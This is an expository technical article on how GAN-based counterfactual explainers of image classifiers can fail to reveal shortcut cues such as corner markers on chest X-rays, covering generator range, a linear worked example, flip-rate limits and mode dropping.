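# Classifier cues that a generative model cannot show: missed shortcuts in GAN counterfactual explanations

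## How a GAN counterfactual explains a classifier

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is a copy of a picture, changed just enough that the classifier gives a different answer. A person compares the two pictures and takes the difference as the reason for the first answer. Many counterfactual explainers make the copy with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network that learns from examples to produce realistic images. The copy can differ from the original only in ways that the GAN can draw, but the classifier may depend on features that the GAN cannot draw.

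On chest X-rays, for example, radiology technicians place a small marker, typically a letter L or R, near the corner to distinguish the patient's left side from the right. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 using the same approach as several recent publications. The positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, the negative ones came from a single American hospital, and the two sets had different styles of marker. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the marker more common among positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

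Suppose a hospital wants an explanation of such a classifier, and the explainer returns a copy with clearer lungs, the verdict "no COVID-19" and the corner letter exactly as it was. A radiologist would conclude that the lungs decide the matter. That is at best part of the truth, and nothing in the two pictures would correct it. (The explanation is hypothetical. The GANs that DeGrave and colleagues trained did add and remove markers.)

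### Classifiers and shortcuts

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture as input and outputs a number for each class, usually a probability, such as 0.83 for pneumonia and 0.17 for healthy. A cut-off, often 0.5, turns the probability into a decision. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs match the labels that people have assigned to a large set of pictures. The labels record which class each picture belongs to, but not why.

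A cue is any property of an image that, when changed, changes the classifier's output. Cloudy lungs are a cue that a pneumonia classifier should use. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the classifier is meant to detect. Some shortcuts come from the world. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a network that should tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear mostly in front of water, so the background predicts the label. Other shortcuts come from how the data was collected, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Networks tend to pick up a shortcut when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the proper cue, and a printed letter is among the least noisy signals in an X-ray.

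*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how much a network can gain this way. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the study's films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so ranking patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained to name the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of films from either place, and heat maps of its activity highlighted the metal token in the corner.

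That network classified films by hospital, so its heat maps do not prove that a pneumonia classifier uses the token. Zech and colleagues found better evidence by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common in both, the AUC was 0.739 on new films from the same hospitals and 0.732 on films from a third hospital system, in Indiana. When nearly all the cases were at Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on films from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana films. The classifier was exploiting the hospital's identity, and it did not need the token to do so, because most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the source in a sample of NIH films.

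### Why the explanation needs a generator

A counterfactual image is an altered version of an image for which the classifier makes a different prediction. In principle, any image with a different prediction would do, as *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes, but a good one stays close to the original. In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) prefer the stricter definition from causal theory, in which they change one factor, such as a beard, and let everything that depends on it change too before checking the classifier's prediction. The usual GAN explainer instead starts with the desired prediction and looks for an image that produces it.

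The most direct search for a counterfactual doesn't need a GAN. It computes how the classifier's output responds to each pixel, then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that moves the output toward the opposite verdict. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* that this is how adversarial attacks are made. The verdict flips, but the changes are scattered and too faint to see, let alone interpret. The classifier does respond to those pixels, so the answer is correct in a sense, but it is useless to a radiologist.

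A generator confines the search to images that look like X-rays. In its basic form the generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, a list of numbers drawn at random, into an image. A second network, the discriminator $D$, receives real and generated images and puts out the probability that an image is real. Training pits the two against each other over one quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

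Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to increase this quantity, which pushes $D$ toward 1 on real images $x$ and toward 0 on generated ones. It adjusts the generator's weights to decrease the quantity, which pushes $D$ toward 1 on generated images. After many rounds, the generated images resemble the training set, and in a well-behaved generator a small change in the latent code changes something a person can recognise, such as the width of the heart. The formula does not include the classifier under study. It also does not require every real image to have a latent code that reproduces it, so some images may fall outside the generator's range, the set of all images it can output.

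Cohen and colleagues saw the drawback of this restriction when they varied the size of the latent code in an autoencoder, a simpler relative of the GAN that learns to compress images and rebuild them. With a large code, the explanations for an enlarged heart were spotty and did not clearly vary the heart. With a smaller code, the heart grew and shrank as it should, but with too small a code, fine structures such as the ribs disappeared. A generator keeps unreadable speckle out of the explanation because it cannot draw it, but the same limit can also keep out a small letter on which the classifier's decision depends.

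### Editing the latent code

There are two main ways to build the explainer, and one of them searches among latent codes. A real X-ray does not come with a code, so the explainer needs an encoder $E$, a network that maps an image $x$ to a code from which the generator can redraw it. The redrawn picture, $G(E(x))$, is the reconstruction. The explainer then moves the code a little, decodes it into a new image, runs the classifier on that image, and carries on until the verdict changes. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, a survey from 2024, write the general form of such a search as a minimisation. In the notation used above it is

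$$z_{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_z \; \ell\big(f(G(z)),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, c\big(x,\, G(z)\big)$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $y'$ the verdict the explainer is after. The loss $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives that verdict, the cost $c$ is small when the new image stays close to the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The counterfactual image is $G(z_{\text{cf}})$.

Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, applied this design to chest X-rays with StyleGAN2, a GAN known for sharp and controllable images. They trained it together with an encoder and kept the classifier fixed. They chose eight main directions in the latent space rather than following gradients, moved the codes of 600 X-rays per disease along each direction, and ranked the directions by their average effect on the classifier's output. For each X-ray, they then tried the strongest directions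 in turn until the prediction flipped. The flip rate, the share of images whose prediction changed, was 91 to 95%, depending on the disease. The search took five minutes, compared with twelve hours for an older method that tests the latent coordinates one by one.

The altered images look persuasive. When one healthy film was altered so that the classifier labeled it as cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the heart became wider. Another film gained a pacemaker, which is not part of the disease but often accompanies it. An explainer of this type can therefore expose an unintended cue if its generator has learned to draw that cue. The clinical check was less informative about shortcuts. Radiologists listed the signs of each disease and then looked for those signs in altered versions of ten healthy films, so the check could not detect a shortcut that the generator had failed to draw.

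### Translating the image directly

The other design dispenses with the search. An image-to-image network takes the whole picture as input and outputs the altered picture in a single pass. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, built theirs on CycleGAN, an architecture that learns to convert between two collections of images without needing matched pairs. One generator, $G$, turns healthy X-rays into pneumonia X-rays, another, $F$, does the reverse, and each has its own discriminator. The two generators train on this sum, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ stands for the usual contest with both discriminators:

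$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}}$$

The cycle term penalises any difference between $x$ and $F(G(x))$, so that an image converted to the other class and back still shows the same patient. The identity term penalises changes to an image that already belongs to the target class. The last term is the squared distance between the classifier's output on the altered image and full confidence in the opposite class.

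The system's ability to explain the classifier depends mostly on that last term. On 2,972 test X-rays, the full system flipped a pneumonia classifier's verdict in 94.68% of cases, while an ordinary CycleGAN without the classifier term flipped it in 37.75%. An ordinary CycleGAN learns how two collections of pictures differ, whether or not the classifier uses the difference. The GANs of DeGrave and colleagues also learned from the collections alone, but their classifiers reliably changed verdict on the results, so those classifiers evidently used much of what set the collections apart. In the examples that Mertes and colleagues show, the lungs keep their structure and become cloudier or clearer. They expected this because the pneumonia label in their data means lung opacity. A flip proves that the alteration as a whole was enough to change the verdict, but it doesn't show what else would have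 changed it.

GANs are no longer the leading tool for producing counterfactual explanations. Kirilenko and colleagues already called diffusion models, which form an image by removing noise in many small steps, the state of the art. Recent explainers such as *CLEAR* (2026) and *CounterFlow* (2026) use flow models, which transform one image into another along a learned path. GAN explainers still appear in medical imaging. For example, *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) tests one on tuberculosis and brain-tumour images.

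### False negatives and false positives

Here, a false negative is a cue that the classifier uses but the explainer never shows, however many images it is given. The term does not refer to missed diagnoses. A cue missing from a single counterfactual image does not count as a false negative, because that image needs only one change sufficient to alter the classifier's output and can leave other cues as they were.

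A hypothetical classifier gives a film 0 to 3 points for cloudy lungs and 2 points for the style of letter common among COVID-19 films, and it returns "COVID-19" at 3 points or more. The explainer can redraw lungs but not letters. If a film has 3 points for the lungs and 2 for the letter, clearing the lungs lowers its score from 5 to 2 and flips the verdict. A film with slightly cloudy lungs and the same letter scores 1 plus 2, which is just enough for a positive verdict, and clearing the lungs flips that too. Clouding the lungs flips negative verdicts to positive. The flip rate is 100%, and every change shown is one that the classifier really uses. But no explanation shows the letter, even though the slightly cloudy film would have been negative without it.

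A false positive is the opposite error, a displayed change that does not matter to the classifier. Researchers have given it a good deal of attention. *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) uses the term for irrelevant differences that an earlier, loosely constrained generator displayed along with the relevant ones. Parafita and Vitrià worry about a subtler version, in which a change appears only because it makes the real cause more likely, and the viewer mistakes that change for the cause. A viewer can catch a false positive by editing the displayed feature by hand and running the classifier again, but with a false negative, the picture does not show which feature to test.

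The training objectives also guard against false positives more than missed cues. In the loss that Mertes and colleagues use, the cycle and identity terms discourage unnecessary changes, but no term penalizes the generator for failing to alter a cue that the classifier uses, as long as other changes flip the classifier's decision.

A cue can also disappear before any editing begins. Cohen and colleagues passed X-rays through their autoencoder without editing them, then ran three existing classifiers on the reconstructions. For films with a positive label, the predicted probability of disease fell by 0.12 on average, so the reconstructions had lost something the classifiers relied on. In the worst case, one classifier's mean output for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) fell from 0.54 to 0.32, crossing the 0.5 cut-off.

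## The range of a generator and the cues outside it

The drop that Cohen and colleagues measured comes from a general limit. A redrawn X-ray has to lie in the generator's range, and many real X-rays have no close match there. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, write range(G) for this set of images. If the latent code $z$ consists of $k$ numbers, it is

$$\text{range}(G) = \{\, G(z) : z \in \mathbb{R}^k \,\}$$

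If a generator's latent code is shorter than the image, its range has zero volume in the space of all images, just as an ideal sheet of paper has an area but no volume. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved this for generators built from the usual network layers in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. For example, in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) trained a GAN on celebrity faces that turns a latent code of 100 numbers into a picture of 12,288 numbers. The faces it can draw form something like a crumpled sheet with at most 100 dimensions in a space of 12,288.

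Real images probably occupy a thin set too. Arjovsky and Bottou show that the overlap between two such sets makes up a zero share of each unless they line up perfectly, which a tiny random disturbance would prevent. Taken literally, this result means that almost every real photograph lies outside the range of almost every GAN.

That is too strict to be useful, since a reconstruction with an invisible error still has every cue that a person could name. The size of the error matters more. Bora and colleagues measured it by searching for the code whose image came closest to each test photograph of a face. The remaining squared error averaged 0.020 per pixel, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. A poor search could also cause this error, so they ran the same search on images that the GAN itself had generated, and it recovered them almost perfectly. Most of the error on real faces therefore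 comes from the limits of the GAN's range, assuming (as they did) that the search works equally well on real faces.

An average over pixels is a poor measure of how well a generator reproduces any particular cue, though. If it erases a letter covering 25 of the 4,096 pixels in such a picture, and each of those pixels is off by 1, the erasure adds only about 0.006 to the average.

### When a generator can show a cue

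Let $c(x)$ be the value of a cue in image $x$. For a marker, $c(x)$ is 1 if the film has it and 0 if not. An explainer that searches among latent codes can show the cue only if both of these hold:

1. The range contains images that differ in the cue, so there are codes $z_1$ and $z_2$ with $c(G(z_1)) \neq c(G(z_2))$.
2. The search can move from one such image to the other, starting from the code of the image it has to explain.

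A generator that prints the same L on every film fails the first condition, even though every image it produces has a marker. If a generator's only images without an L also show a different patient, the explainer may satisfy both conditions and still produce a picture that nobody could use to identify the L as the reason.

A cue can fail to appear in two ways. An erased cue disappears when the generator reconstructs a real image, so a marker on the film $x$ is missing from $G(E(x))$. A copied cue survives reconstruction, but the generator never adds, removes or alters it. Erasure is the typical risk of searching among latent codes, because everything in the picture has to fit into a short code. Copying is more typical of image-to-image networks such as the CycleGAN of Mertes and colleagues, which receive the marker as part of the input and can pass it on. Across all patients, the outputs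 of such a network may include films with and without the marker, but each patient has only one output, which leaves the marker as it was in the input.

Some explainers are designed to copy parts of the original picture. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a function called RePaint that resets parts of the altered picture to the original pixels, so that fewer things change at once. A cue in one of those parts cannot change.

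### The linear case

The effect is easiest to see in a generator that only multiplies the code by a fixed matrix, $G(z) = Az$. Each column of $A$ is a pattern the size of the image, and the generator can do no more than add these patterns together in different amounts. Let the classifier's score be $w \cdot x$, with one weight per pixel. The score of a generated image and its gradient with respect to the code are

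$$w \cdot G(z) = w^\top A z, \qquad \nabla_z \,\big(w \cdot G(z)\big) = A^\top w$$

A search that follows this gradient with step size $\eta$ changes the code by $\eta A^\top w$ and the image by $\eta A A^\top w$.

Now split the weights into $w = w_\parallel + w_\perp$, where $w_\parallel$ is a combination of the columns of $A$ and $w_\perp$ is orthogonal to all of them. Orthogonal means $A^\top w_\perp = 0$, so

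$$A^\top w = A^\top w_\parallel$$

and $w_\perp$ has dropped out of the gradient. It drops out of the score as well, since $w_\perp \cdot Az = 0$ for every code. Two classifiers that differ only in $w_\perp$ therefore get identical explanations from the same starting code, pixel for pixel, however large the difference between them.

On real images the same two classifiers can disagree completely. The closest reconstruction $Az_0$ of a real image leaves a remainder $r = x - Az_0$, which is orthogonal to the columns of $A$, and

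$$w \cdot x - w \cdot Az_0 = w_\perp \cdot r$$

The left side is the reconstruction gap, the difference between the classifier's output on a real image and its output on the reconstruction. If the classifier uses cues in the remainder, their effect appears in this gap but not in the explanation.

Real generators are not linear, but the same thing happens at every step of the search. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives the update as $z \leftarrow z + \eta \nabla_z f(G(z))$, and by the chain rule

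$$\nabla_z f(G(z)) = J_G(z)^\top \, \nabla_x f(G(z))$$

The Jacobian $J_G(z)$, a matrix that records how each pixel responds to a small change in each number of the code, takes the place of $A$. Its columns span the directions in which the generated image can move from its current point, which *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) calls the tangent space. These directions change with the code, so the generator may be able to alter a cue at one code that it cannot alter at another, unless the cue never varies anywhere in the range.

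*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same algebra to show how a company could hide a biased model. In one example, a bank's classifier puts a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equal 0.4 times income. It can then add 1,000 times (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score without changing any decision, because the added term is always zero. An explanation that reads off the weights now shows such large values for income and taxes that gender looks negligible. The paper's remedy is to discard the part of the explanation that points away from the data.

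Discarding directions is sound as long as real data never vary in them. A generator discards the directions outside its own range, but real X-rays do vary outside that range. The discarded part can therefore include weights that determine how the classifier labels real cases.

### A marker that decides the verdict

Suppose an X-ray consists of just three numbers: lung opacity $a$, from 0 (clear) to 3 (very cloudy), heart size $b$, and a marker $m$, which is 1 or 0. The classifier returns "pneumonia" if this score is above zero:

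$$\text{score} = a + 4m - 2$$

The classifier's weights are $w = (1, 0, 4)$. It labels any film with the marker positive, whatever the lungs look like, and labels a film without the marker positive only if opacity exceeds 2.

A film with nearly clear lungs, $a = 0.5$, and a marker scores 2.5, and removing the marker would lower the score to −1.5. A counterfactual from a generator that could draw all three features would mainly fade the marker. The gradient is $(1, 0, 4)$, so each step changes the marker four times as much as the opacity. The score reaches zero once the marker has faded to about 0.41 of its strength, while opacity has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.35.

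If the generator has only the two columns $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, it can draw lungs and hearts but no markers. The gradient shrinks to $A^\top w = (1, 0)$, without the 4 for the marker. The reconstruction also lacks the marker, so it scores −1.5 and is classified as healthy, although the real film was positive. If the explainer then looks for the opposite of "healthy", it raises the opacity above 2, and the viewer learns that the lungs would have to be much cloudier to be classified as pneumonia, even though the real film already is, with nearly clear lungs.

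The explainer might instead search for an image that gets the opposite verdict to the real film's. The reconstruction already gets that verdict, so the search stops before its first step. A viewer who compares the reconstruction with the real film could notice the missing letter, but not if the explainer displays the reconstruction as the "before" picture.

A generator that copies the marker from the input has the form $G(z) = Az + r$, where $r$ contains the marker. The gradient is again $(1, 0)$, but the marker still adds four points to the score, which is now $a + 2$. Opacity would have to fall below −2 to change the classifier's decision, but it cannot fall below 0, so the explainer finds no counterfactual.

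| Film | Score of the real film | Generator that erases the marker | Generator that copies the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity 0.5, marker | 2.5 | Starts at −1.5, flips when opacity rises above 2 | No flip |
| Opacity 2.5, marker | 4.5 | Starts at 0.5, flips when opacity falls below 2 | No flip |
| Opacity 0.5, no marker | −1.5 | Flips when opacity rises above 2 | Flips when opacity rises above 2 |
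| Opacity 2.5, no marker | 0.5 | Flips when opacity falls below 2 | Flips when opacity falls below 2 |

The cloudy film with a marker is the worst case. The erasing generator produces a textbook explanation for it, in which the lungs clear and the classifier's verdict changes to "healthy". The explanation is false, because the classifier would still call the real film positive if the lungs were clear.

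### Five reasons why a cue stays hidden

An explainer fails to reveal a cue if none of its pictures visibly changes that cue. This can happen for five reasons, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

**The cue is outside the range.** Bau and colleagues found that GANs which fail to learn a kind of object tend to leave it out entirely, so viewers see no sign that anything is missing. Only a larger range will help here, not a better search. *Generator Surgery for Compressed Sensing* (2021) enlarges the range by removing a trained generator's early layers and searching over the inputs to the remaining layers, which gives the search more numbers to adjust. This significantly reduced the distance to real images.

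**The cue is in the range but very improbable.** Bora and colleagues penalise the length of the code to keep the search near codes that are likely in training. An explainer with such a penalty may never reach the rare code that produces the cue. Parafita and Vitrià describe a related problem in face editors. The adversarial loss penalises unrealistic pictures, so the generator gets little proper training on rare combinations, such as a woman with a moustache. It may then fail to add the moustache, or may make the rest of the face more masculine so that the moustache fits. This is a particular problem for shortcuts, because the pictures that would expose them can be rare too. For example, a healthy film with a marker that predicts pneumonia would expose the shortcut, but the marker rarely appears on healthy films.

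**The encoder or the search does not reach the cue.** Bau and colleagues found that searches over the latent code of a deep generator quickly get trapped in local minima, so they inverted only the later layers. Cohen and colleagues' method takes a single step along the gradient and varies only its length. *ACAT* (2023) points out that one straight step may never reach a proper counterfactual, depending on how the classifier responds along the way.

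Bender and colleagues show how much the search for a counterfactual can matter. They trained a classifier on synthetic pictures of squares, and it came to rely on the background. Their explainer reversed 100% of the classifier's predictions when a smoothed imitation of the classifier guided the search, but only 2% without the smoothing. Both searches used the same generator, a diffusion model rather than a GAN, so the generator's range cannot explain the 2% result.

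**The cue is entangled with a more striking change.** Suppose the lung pattern in the marker example also brightens the letter a little, making its column $(1, 0, 0.25)$. One unit of this pattern adds 1 point through opacity and $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ point through the marker. Half the effect comes from the letter, but the viewer sees lungs filling up. *Explaining in Style* (2021) criticises earlier explainers for changing all relevant attributes at once. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) reports side changes in its own face explainer and welcomes them as a sign of realism, since attributes go together in real faces. Such changes are a drawback for finding shortcuts, because a shortcut goes together with the label by definition.

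**Viewers can miss a cue that the image shows.** ACE, one of the diffusion explainers that Bender and colleagues tested, often reversed the classifier's verdict with images that were hard to tell from the originals. Staying within the generator's range does not rule this out because, as Zaher and colleagues note, a versatile generator can itself produce adversarial images, which change the verdict without changing anything meaningful. To steer the search toward changes that people can see, they measure distance with networks trained to resist adversarial changes and begin with a whole path from the image to a real example of the other class.

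### Why a high flip rate does not prove that all cues were found

Changing one sufficient cue can reverse a classifier's decision. This is how an explainer that could only redraw lungs reached a flip rate of 100% on the point-scoring classifier described earlier.

Alipour and colleagues define two probabilities that help to say what a flip establishes. For an attribute that is present ($a$) or absent ($\hat a$), and a verdict that is positive ($y$) or negative ($\hat y$), they are

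$$\text{NEC} = P(\hat y_{A \leftarrow \hat a} \mid a, y), \qquad \text{SUF} = P(y_{A \leftarrow a} \mid \hat a, \hat y)$$

NEC, the probability of necessity, is the chance that a positive image turns negative when it loses the attribute. SUF, the probability of sufficiency, is the chance that a negative image turns positive when it gains the attribute. In the example with opacity, heart size and marker, the marker and high opacity both have a sufficiency of 1. A perfect flip rate on negative films shows that one of them is sufficient but gives no information about the other. Alipour and colleagues estimate both probabilities from generated images, so a cue that their generator cannot draw would get no score.

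The flip rate can favour the worse generator. In the table, the generator that erases the marker flips all four films, while the one that copies it flips two. But from the failed flips, the user can at least infer that something other than the lungs and heart is keeping the classifier's verdict from changing.

Some search procedures are designed to stop examining an image once they find one cue that is enough to explain it. *Explaining in Style* introduces StylEx, an explainer that looks for the latent coordinate with the largest average effect on the classifier. It then sets aside every image on which that coordinate had a large effect and looks for the next coordinate among the remaining images. If two cues always affect the classifier on the same images, StylEx may never find the second.

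Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, try to find cues beyond the obvious one. They call an explanation trivial if it only changes the attribute that the classifier is meant to detect, such as the smile for a smile classifier. Their explainer, DiVE, estimates how strongly each latent factor influences the classifier and can hold the strongest ones fixed, so that the search must change something else, perhaps hair colour. Similarly, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls for a set of counterfactuals per image that together reveal every relevant feature. Both approaches make the search more thorough, but neither extends the generator's range. With opacity fixed, the generator that erases markers can change only heart size, which has a weight of zero.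 The search then fails, exactly as it would for a classifier that used only the lungs.

Bender and colleagues tested how far an explainer's flip rate and its usefulness can diverge. They added a copyright tag to celebrity photographs so that the tag correlated with smiling, trained a smile classifier on them, and ran four diffusion explainers. A simulated user with perfect knowledge then used the counterfactuals to correct the training data, and the researchers retrained the classifier. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors on untainted test images that retraining removed. An explainer called DiME flipped 88.5% of predictions, with a gain of 3.0%. The researchers' own explainer, SCE, which blocks changes it has already shown, flipped 94.0%, with a gain of 69.6%. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images chosen so that the hospital predicted cancer, DiME flipped 93%, but the classifier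 was slightly worse after retraining. SCE flipped only 53%, with a gain of 22.0%.

Missed cues are probably only part of the reason. When Bender and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the smile classifier, only 12.4% of DiME's flips on the tagged photographs also worked on the imitation, so most of them depended on quirks of the original network. On the synthetic squares, SCE still reached a gain of 89.9% without its blocking mechanism, compared with 93.4% with it. Still, DiME had the highest flip rate on Camelyon17, so anyone choosing an explainer by that measure would have picked it.

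### Generators trained on other data

Whether the range contains images that differ in a cue depends heavily on the generator's training images. Many explainers train the generator on the classifier's own training set. Rodríguez and colleagues regard that as a limitation, and the generator in DiVE can be trained on a different dataset. Alipour and colleagues likewise use pretrained GANs, regardless of what data they were trained on. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) goes further and replaces dataset-specific generators with foundation models, which are large pretrained generators that cover a broad variety of images. The main advantage is that nobody has to train a new generator for each task.

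A generator may be unable to add or remove the cue behind a shortcut. Many shortcuts are specific to one dataset, like the metal token that identified the hospital in the X-rays of Zech and colleagues. A face generator trained on photographs from a different source is unlikely to put a copyright tag in the bottom right corner. A generator trained on X-rays from a single hospital might draw that hospital's marker on every image, in which case no two images in its range would differ in that marker.

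But in the classifier's own data, a strong shortcut nearly always appears with its label, so a generator trained on that data may learn the two as a single change. Films from many hospitals, with marker styles that have little to do with disease, would make it more likely to learn them separately.

A generator trained on the same data as the classifier may still not learn the cues the classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* gives the example of a GAN trained on retinal images, which may not generate the signs of a particular disease. It would then be impossible to use that GAN to explain a classifier for the disease, so StylEx includes the classifier in the GAN's training.

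### Is a cue outside the range "unrealistic"?

One could object that none of this is a defect, because counterfactual explainers use generators precisely to keep out unrealistic images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) treats plausibility as a requirement that adversarial images violate, and recommends generative models as a principled way to capture what real data look like. One could extend this view to say that anything the generator cannot produce is unrealistic, and that the classifier's response to it needs no explanation.

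The images that a classifier will meet can contain cues outside a generator's range. Dismissing a cue as unrealistic because a generator cannot produce it is reasonable for faint speckle that no camera or scanner would produce, but not for markers, which appear on real films. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses test sets made up entirely of real images with a possible shortcut: 202 chest X-rays with pacemakers, 164 with chest drains, and 173 skin photographs with rulers. If a generator erases the ruler, its picture is further from the real photograph, so it is wrong to call the ruler unrealistic.

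In a more careful version of the argument, markers are real but some combinations of marker and diagnosis are not. If every positive film comes from one source and every negative film from another, no negative film in the data carries the first source's marker. Parafita and Vitrià use causal theory to answer that an image can be improbable in the collected data yet possible after an intervention, and that a generator for explanations has to be able to draw it. DeGrave and colleagues made such an intervention when they swapped the markers of two X-rays. Whether explanations should have to look realistic is a separate dispute, but a film with a swapped marker would look realistic anyway, since a technician could produce one by using a different letter.

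## Dropped modes and truncation

A generator can fail to produce some kinds of image or object that were in its training data, such as X-ray films with a letter R marker in the corner. Each such kind is called a mode, and the failure is called mode dropping. Users can cause a similar loss after training through truncation, a common setting that makes generated images cleaner but less varied. In both cases the remaining images look good, so someone using an explainer cannot tell from them that a cue is missing.

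### Why training tolerates omissions

The generator's weights change only in response to the discriminator's output on generated images. If the generator draws a smeared X-ray, the discriminator gives it a low score, and the gradient of that score indicates how to improve the image. If the generator never draws an X-ray with an R, the discriminator has no generated X-ray with an R to score. Real X-rays with an R affect the generator only indirectly, by changing the discriminator.

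Suppose that 2% of the training films have a marker, and that the generator reproduces the other 98% perfectly but never draws a marker. Arjovsky and Bottou give the output of the best possible discriminator as

$$D^*(x) = \frac{P_r(x)}{P_r(x) + P_g(x)}$$

where $P_r$ and $P_g$ are the probability densities of real and generated images. Here $D^*$ equals 0.98/1.98, or about 0.495, on every image that the generator makes, compared with 0.5 for a flawless generator. It equals 1 on films with a marker, but the generator never makes one. Since the score is the same for all generated images, its gradient gives the generator no direction in which to improve. A real discriminator varies more smoothly than this ideal one, so some pull toward the missing films probably remains, but it is weak.

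The asymmetry also appears in the quantity that training minimises. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the order matters:

$$KL(P_r \| P_g) = \int P_r \log\frac{P_r}{P_g}\,dx, \qquad KL(P_g \| P_r) = \int P_g \log\frac{P_g}{P_r}\,dx$$

In the example, the left-hand divergence is infinite, because films with a marker exist but the generator never produces them. The right-hand one is only $\log(1/0.98)$, about 0.02. In practice, many GANs train the generator to minimise $-\log D(G(z))$, because the original formula's $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ gives vanishing gradients once the discriminator is confident. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, with an optimal discriminator, the gradient of this replacement loss is the gradient of $KL(P_g \| P_r)$ minus twice a symmetric divergence. Training therefore penalises fake-looking images very heavily and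 missing images very lightly.

But a small penalty for dropping modes does not favour dropping them. Ian Goodfellow points out in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that minimising $KL(P_g \| P_r)$ favours covering as many modes as the model can. The divergence is smallest when $P_g$ matches $P_r$ exactly, so when modes are missing, something other than the divergence must have kept training from reaching that minimum. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) cites a proof that a discriminator of realistic size cannot, in general, detect that modes are missing.

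Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, trace the problem to the way the loss treats real and generated images separately. If a single boundary divides the two groups, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its images just across that boundary, and training can get stuck there. Their remedy is a "relativistic" loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one:

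$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{z,x}\big[f\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\big], \qquad f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$$

Here $D$ is a raw score, not a probability. In effect, each real image now has its own boundary nearby. The researchers tested this on StackedMNIST, a dataset that combines handwritten digits in threes to give 1,000 equally common combinations. With the same small network and the same stabilising penalties, the classic loss produced 693 of the combinations and the relativistic loss produced all 1,000. In a separate comparison of complete systems, StyleGAN2 produced 940.

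Shortcuts are seldom evenly spread. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) tested generators on synthetic data with one large mode and one small one. An ordinary GAN missed the small mode, and so did AdaGAN, which combines several GANs to cover more modes. A variational autoencoder, which is trained without a discriminator, also missed it, so adversarial training cannot be the only cause.

### Missing people and fences

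Bau and colleagues studied what GANs leave out when they generate images of rooms and churches, where software can recognise most of the objects. They ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, and compared how much of the picture each class covered. Among the bedroom generators, WGAN-GP generated too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got these right but generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. Progressive GAN left out many people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

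To put the differences into one number, the researchers defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD):

$$\text{FSD} = \|\mu_g - \mu_t\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

The vectors $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ hold the average area of each class in the generated and the training images. The matrices $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ record how much the areas vary and which classes vary together. On bedrooms, the FSD was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms had an FSD of 5.57, so even StyleGAN's score was well above sampling noise.

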